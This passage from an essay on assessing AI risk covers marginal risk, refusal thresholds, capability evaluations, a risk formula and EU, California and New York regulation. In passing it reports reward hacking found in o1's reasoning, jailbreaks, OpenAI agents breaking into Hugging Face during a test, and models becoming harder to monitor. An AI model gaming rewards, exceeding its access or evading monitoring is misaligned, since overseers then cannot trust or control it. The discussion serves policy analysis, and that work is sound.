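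They also recommend measuring *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to that from existing models and other technology. This is the comparison with n₀ in the earlier formula for net effect. In 2024 they reported that openly released models added little risk in automated discovery of software flaws, but substantial risk in creating sexual images of people without their consent. Such findings can go out of date quickly. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 2026 campaigners and researchers were urging European leaders to act because the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities.

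### When refusing is cheap

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse, including cheating on homework, and think it applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. They agree that it makes sense to study models to understand the harm from false legal or medical advice, and they mention an investigation in which most models often gave wrong answers about an election. Even within misuse, they allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

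They originally listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person agreed. They still consider it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images. The model has no more context here than it has with phishing, but refusing these requests prevents less legitimate use.

Under the earlier rule for acting on an uncertain prediction, refusing is worthwhile when the probability of misuse exceeds c/(c + m), where c is the harm of refusing an honest request and m is the harm of granting a harmful one. Suppose, with invented figures, that c is 1 for both nude images and persuasive emails. If m is 100 for an abusive image, developers should block nude images when more than about 1% of requests are abusive. If m is only 5 for a phishing email, because a filter will probably catch it, they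 should block persuasive emails only when more than about 17% of requests come from fraudsters.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. O'Keefe thinks that finding the best level for each takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements ruling out either level are unhelpful.

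The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether we can tell from a model alone that it is safe, while O'Keefe asks whether changing the model can make people safer. A carmaker can't tell whether a particular journey will be safe, but can still fit seat belts to every car. Since Narayanan and Kapoor accept some refusals, the two sides disagree mainly about how many serious harms resemble the images, which are easy to block, and how many resemble the emails.

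The spread of AI agents since 2024 has somewhat strengthened O'Keefe's position. A chatbot that writes an email receives only the request, while an agent that registers a web address resembling a bank's, builds a false login page and sends the email has information about most of the fraud. A careful criminal can still divide the work among several accounts to make each part look innocent, so safeguards in the model are likely to stop careless criminals more often than careful ones.

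### Testing a part before anyone builds the car

Engineers faced a similar problem with physical parts long before language models existed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the methods of traditional safety engineers with those of AI developers. The engineers begin with a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and work back to the faults that could cause it. They do this for a particular setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force, because residents are frail and may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important safeguard for the same robot may be a way for maintenance staff to disable it before they approach.

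Engineers sometimes assess a part without knowing its use, and call such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that a carmaker could fit to each wheel, to the back axle or in several other arrangements. In their experience, analysing all the possible arrangements is harder than analysing one actual design. A motor has perhaps a dozen arrangements, far fewer than the uses of a language model, which nobody could list in full.

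McDermid and colleagues still see value in work by a model's developers. They suggest that developers tell engineers the general ways in which the model goes wrong, so that engineers can work out what these mean for each product. One such problem is *distributional shift*, in which a model is given data unlike the data it was trained on. Engineers using the model in a self-driving car would ask whether German road signs differ enough from French ones to send the car the wrong way. The developers' warning is in effect a conditional statement, and the inventors of an optimizer could write one of the same kind.

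Some risks are also easier to notice when assessing the model than when assessing each use. McDermid and colleagues imagine the booking systems for every kind of transport failing in the same way at the same time. Suppose that trains, ferries and planes each use a booking system with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, all three systems will fail together on one day in a million. If all the failures come from one shared model, they will fail together on one day in a hundred. Each company could correctly assess its own risk as 1% and consider that tolerable, because none of them can see that travellers would have no alternative.

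Other failures arise when a model is combined with other components in a product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee writes about feeling overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the situation as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to somebody in crisis. The employer then receives a formal report about what was only a moment of stress.

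The language model in this example might have passed every test, because its reply suited the information it received. A test of the whole chatbot could reveal the false alarm but might not show which component caused it. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to examine how components affect one another, as well as test models.

### What a capability evaluation measures

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, and developers usually run it before release. They may give the model standard tasks, ask experts to attack it, or try it in controlled conditions that resemble real use. McDermid and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels", the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk unless the company adds safeguards. The levels covered biological threats, cyberattacks, AI research, and a model's ability to acquire resources and run more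 copies of itself.

Developers often publish the results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a model. In the card for o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, OpenAI rated the model's risk as low or medium in each of four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model did much better than its predecessor GPT-4o at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Testers who read its written reasoning also found cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as its developers intended.

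Those ratings describe what o1 could contribute to an attack. They don't show how many people would attempt one, or whether the targeted hospital had updated its software. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar criticism of a separate OpenAI study of biological threats. They praise OpenAI for comparing people who used a language model with those who had only the internet, but point out that the study covered a few hours of searching for information. An attacker would also need a laboratory, equipment and materials, and the study did not test whether AI helps people get them.

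Ordinary use can also differ from the tests. An essay on AI risk management from the Knight Institute at Columbia University discusses reports of mental and physical harm to people who use chatbots. Some users have very long conversations, which can weaken the effects of a model's safety training. A test made up of short exchanges would not detect this weakening.

Testers may also fail to find an ability that a model has. If a model does not complete a cyberattack, it may be incapable of one, or the testers may have given it the wrong instructions or tools. McDermid and colleagues doubt that, without a much better understanding of how a model works, anyone can argue convincingly that it is unable to cause a catastrophe. Reading a model's reasoning helped with o1, but they note that nobody knows how faithfully such reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Uuk reports that the European Commission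 has asked developers about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

### From ability to risk

A simple formula shows where an evaluation fits into an estimate of risk. For one kind of deliberate attack, the expected number of extra successes in a year is

R = N · q · u · (1 − d)

Here N is the number of people with access to the model, q is the share who would attempt the attack, u is how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success, and d is the share of those extra successes that safeguards prevent. Multiplying R by the damage from each success gives the expected harm.

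Suppose one person in 100,000 would attempt the attack, and the model raises the chance of success by two percentage points. The table compares three ways of releasing that model.

| All figures invented | Vetted researchers only | Public, on the developer's servers | Public, with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 1,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Expected attackers a year | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
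| Rise in chance of success | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Extra successes that safeguards prevent | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| **Extra successes a year** | **0.00005** | **0.5** | **1.8** |

The evaluation supplies only the third row, which is the same for every release, yet the expected number of extra successes ranges from one in 20,000 years to almost two a year. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because a developer who knows only the test result cannot tell these situations apart. The last column also shows that the factors affect one another. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the developer's safeguards, so a decision about access can also affect d.

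But developers can learn more from a negative result than from a positive one. If the model does not help attackers at all, u is zero, so R is zero however many people have access and whatever they intend. Developers would then know that the model adds nothing to this particular risk, even without knowing the context in which it will be used. In practice, they can at best show that u is very small with present tools, and u may grow when somebody improves the model or connects it to other software. Even so, this is the clearest way a test of the model alone could answer a question about safety.

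A bad test result may also be tolerable in some contexts. McDermid and colleagues observe that jailbreaks have succeeded in tens of per cent of attempts, while safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. That gap would be alarming in an aircraft but might not matter in a program that suggests names for cats.

The formula covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out honest users who believe a wrong answer and agents that do damage nobody wanted, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that a model's knowledge of biological threats leads to harm only if somebody with hostile intentions and suitable resources uses it, and they conclude that a general-purpose model cannot produce this kind of harm by itself. The break-in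 is a harder case because no person intended an attack, although the agents had tools and a network connection, so they were more than a bare model.

Habli and colleagues propose a single *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. One part contains test results for the general model, and other parts cover the finished system and the ethical trade-offs, such as whether a safety measure is unfair to some users. This approach uses both kinds of knowledge well, but the safety case can't be completed until somebody has chosen the use.

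### Restrict the model or prepare everyone else

By 2026 the argument had moved on to whether governments should restrict the release of powerful models. The writer Derek Thompson argued that stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous is justified because even developers do not know all the risks of their models. In a reply for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan prefer *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They would fund security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and tighten screening of synthetic biology orders.

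Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue that restrictions on models don't last. Inspectors can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI doesn't depend on a similarly scarce material, and competitors can match the leading models within months. They also note that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals could use it. Courts and later administrations lifted most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

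Kapoor and Narayanan concede that testing models before release could help if it gives defenders more time. How much it helps depends on how fast the defenders are. If the public gets a dangerous ability four months after the first developer has it, a bank that needs three months to repair its systems will be ready, but a hospital that needs two years will not. They also admit that governments have been slow to pay for resilience. This is the weakest point in their case, because downstream defences protect people only if somebody builds them.

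Kapoor and Narayanan also warn in the essay that if governments rely mainly on restricting access, one discovery that lowers the cost of training could undermine that approach. A much better optimizer could be such a discovery. Two of the most prominent advocates of assessing AI in context have thus described a possible effect of a general method without mentioning an application.

The Knight Institute's essay on risk management similarly warns that making a model safer may not reduce harm. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services, as well as the broken levee, had contributed to the disaster. The essay recommends that organisations deploying AI assess the risks of their own uses, with help from outside experts, but not be responsible for *systemic* risks, which affect society as a whole. That is sensible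 for a single ferry company, which cannot know what train operators and airlines rely on. But somebody has to look for failures that would affect all of them, and the obvious candidates are the model's developer and a regulator.

### How the law divides the work

Regulators first focused on how AI was used. For years before ChatGPT, according to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), they applied each sector's rules to systems that made predictions about jobs, loans, housing or public benefits. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, also sorted AI systems by risk. The EU's Parliament and member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* overview (updated in October 2026) describes the final Act as regulating systems based on their risks and models based on their capabilities.

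The council in the earlier example would encounter both sets of rules. The Act lists deciding who is eligible for public benefits as a high-risk use, so software for that purpose will have to meet strict requirements. Some organisations that deploy high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start, and update the assessment if relevant circumstances change. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still seeking comments on a template for this assessment.

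The company that supplies the underlying language model has separate duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*, a model is likely to count as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must, among other things, tell firms that build on it what it can and cannot do.

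Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. They must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure, even if they give the weights away. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in this category, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also add a model that falls below this threshold because of its abilities or impact. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

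The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its abilities, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Kestrel, the hypothetical optimizer that saves 40% of the computation, would let a developer use 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would otherwise need 1.5 × 10²⁵. The model would be just as capable but would fall below the threshold. The Commission could still add it to the category, but would first have to identify it.

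Context also matters in this part of the Act. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission explained that the models in the systemic-risk category may change as technology advances and society adapts. If banks and hospitals became much harder to attack, a model once in the category might no longer belong there. Narayanan and Kapoor would have little basis to object to this reasoning.

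The duties for models took effect before most of those for high-risk uses. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Lawmakers postponed the main rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. They did so partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. Regulators can find it hard to specify what a proper assessment should contain even when they know the use.

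The amendment that postponed those rules also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers both the material that Narayanan and Kapoor treated as an exception and the material they first included and then withdrew.

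California and New York concentrate on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage severe risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state has already opened registration for developers.

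| Rules | What brings a company under them | Main duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | The task or product | Control the risks of that use | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | A model that can do many tasks | Document the model and inform firms that build on it | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Notify the Commission, and assess and reduce severe risks | Enforceable since August 2026 |
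| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and report incidents within 15 days | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The state laws apply whether a developer sells its model to hospitals or to advertisers, but legislators had particular harms in mind. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A benefits program that wrongly refused 10,000 families one at a time would not qualify, so preventing that harm requires rules about uses.

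Regulators are only beginning to use their powers over models. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that both the European duty to report incidents and the American state laws may fail to cover events like the break-in at Hugging Face. It favours reading the European rules in light of their purpose, so that similar incidents do not go unreported.

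### Do these laws refute the middle claim?

The middle claim can still be true even though governments regulate models before anyone knows their uses. These laws concern severe harms, and none of them requires a developer to show that a general-purpose model will do more good than harm. Similarly, a fire officer can require emergency exits in a new hall without judging whether the concerts will be good. The duty to report incidents requires even less foresight, since it applies only after something has gone wrong.

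The training-compute thresholds don't reflect knowledge of a model's net effect either. Legislators chose 10²⁵ operations in Europe and 10²⁶ in California, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ is presumed to pose a systemic risk in Europe but falls outside the law in California, although its likely effects are the same. The thresholds differ because the legislatures differed in how much uncertainty they would accept and how many companies they wanted to burden.

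The laws alone don't disprove the strong claim either, because a legislature can demand an assessment that nobody knows how to make. The open letter that Uuk describes criticizes the most demanding European duties for relying on what developers declare about their own models, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The evidence against the strong claim comes from the tests. A finding that a model can automate a cyberattack, or that people can easily get around its safeguards, is useful to a bank even if the bank doesn't know who the attackers are.

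The European ban on systems that generate certain sexual images comes closest to contradicting the middle claim. Legislators decided that these systems do more harm than good without knowing who would use them. They could do so because the output is itself the harm, or very close to it. A general-purpose model produces many other things, and the ban does not settle whether those are good on balance.

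The passage of time weakens the middle claim more than the laws do. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can start counting uses on the day of release, so it may be unaware of the mix of uses for only a few weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor want such companies to publish reports on how people use and misuse their models. Regular counts would let everyone else estimate n, the amount of each use, which the inventors of an optimizer never see. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer soon loses the ability to count uses, and outsiders would have to rely on surveys and reported incidents.
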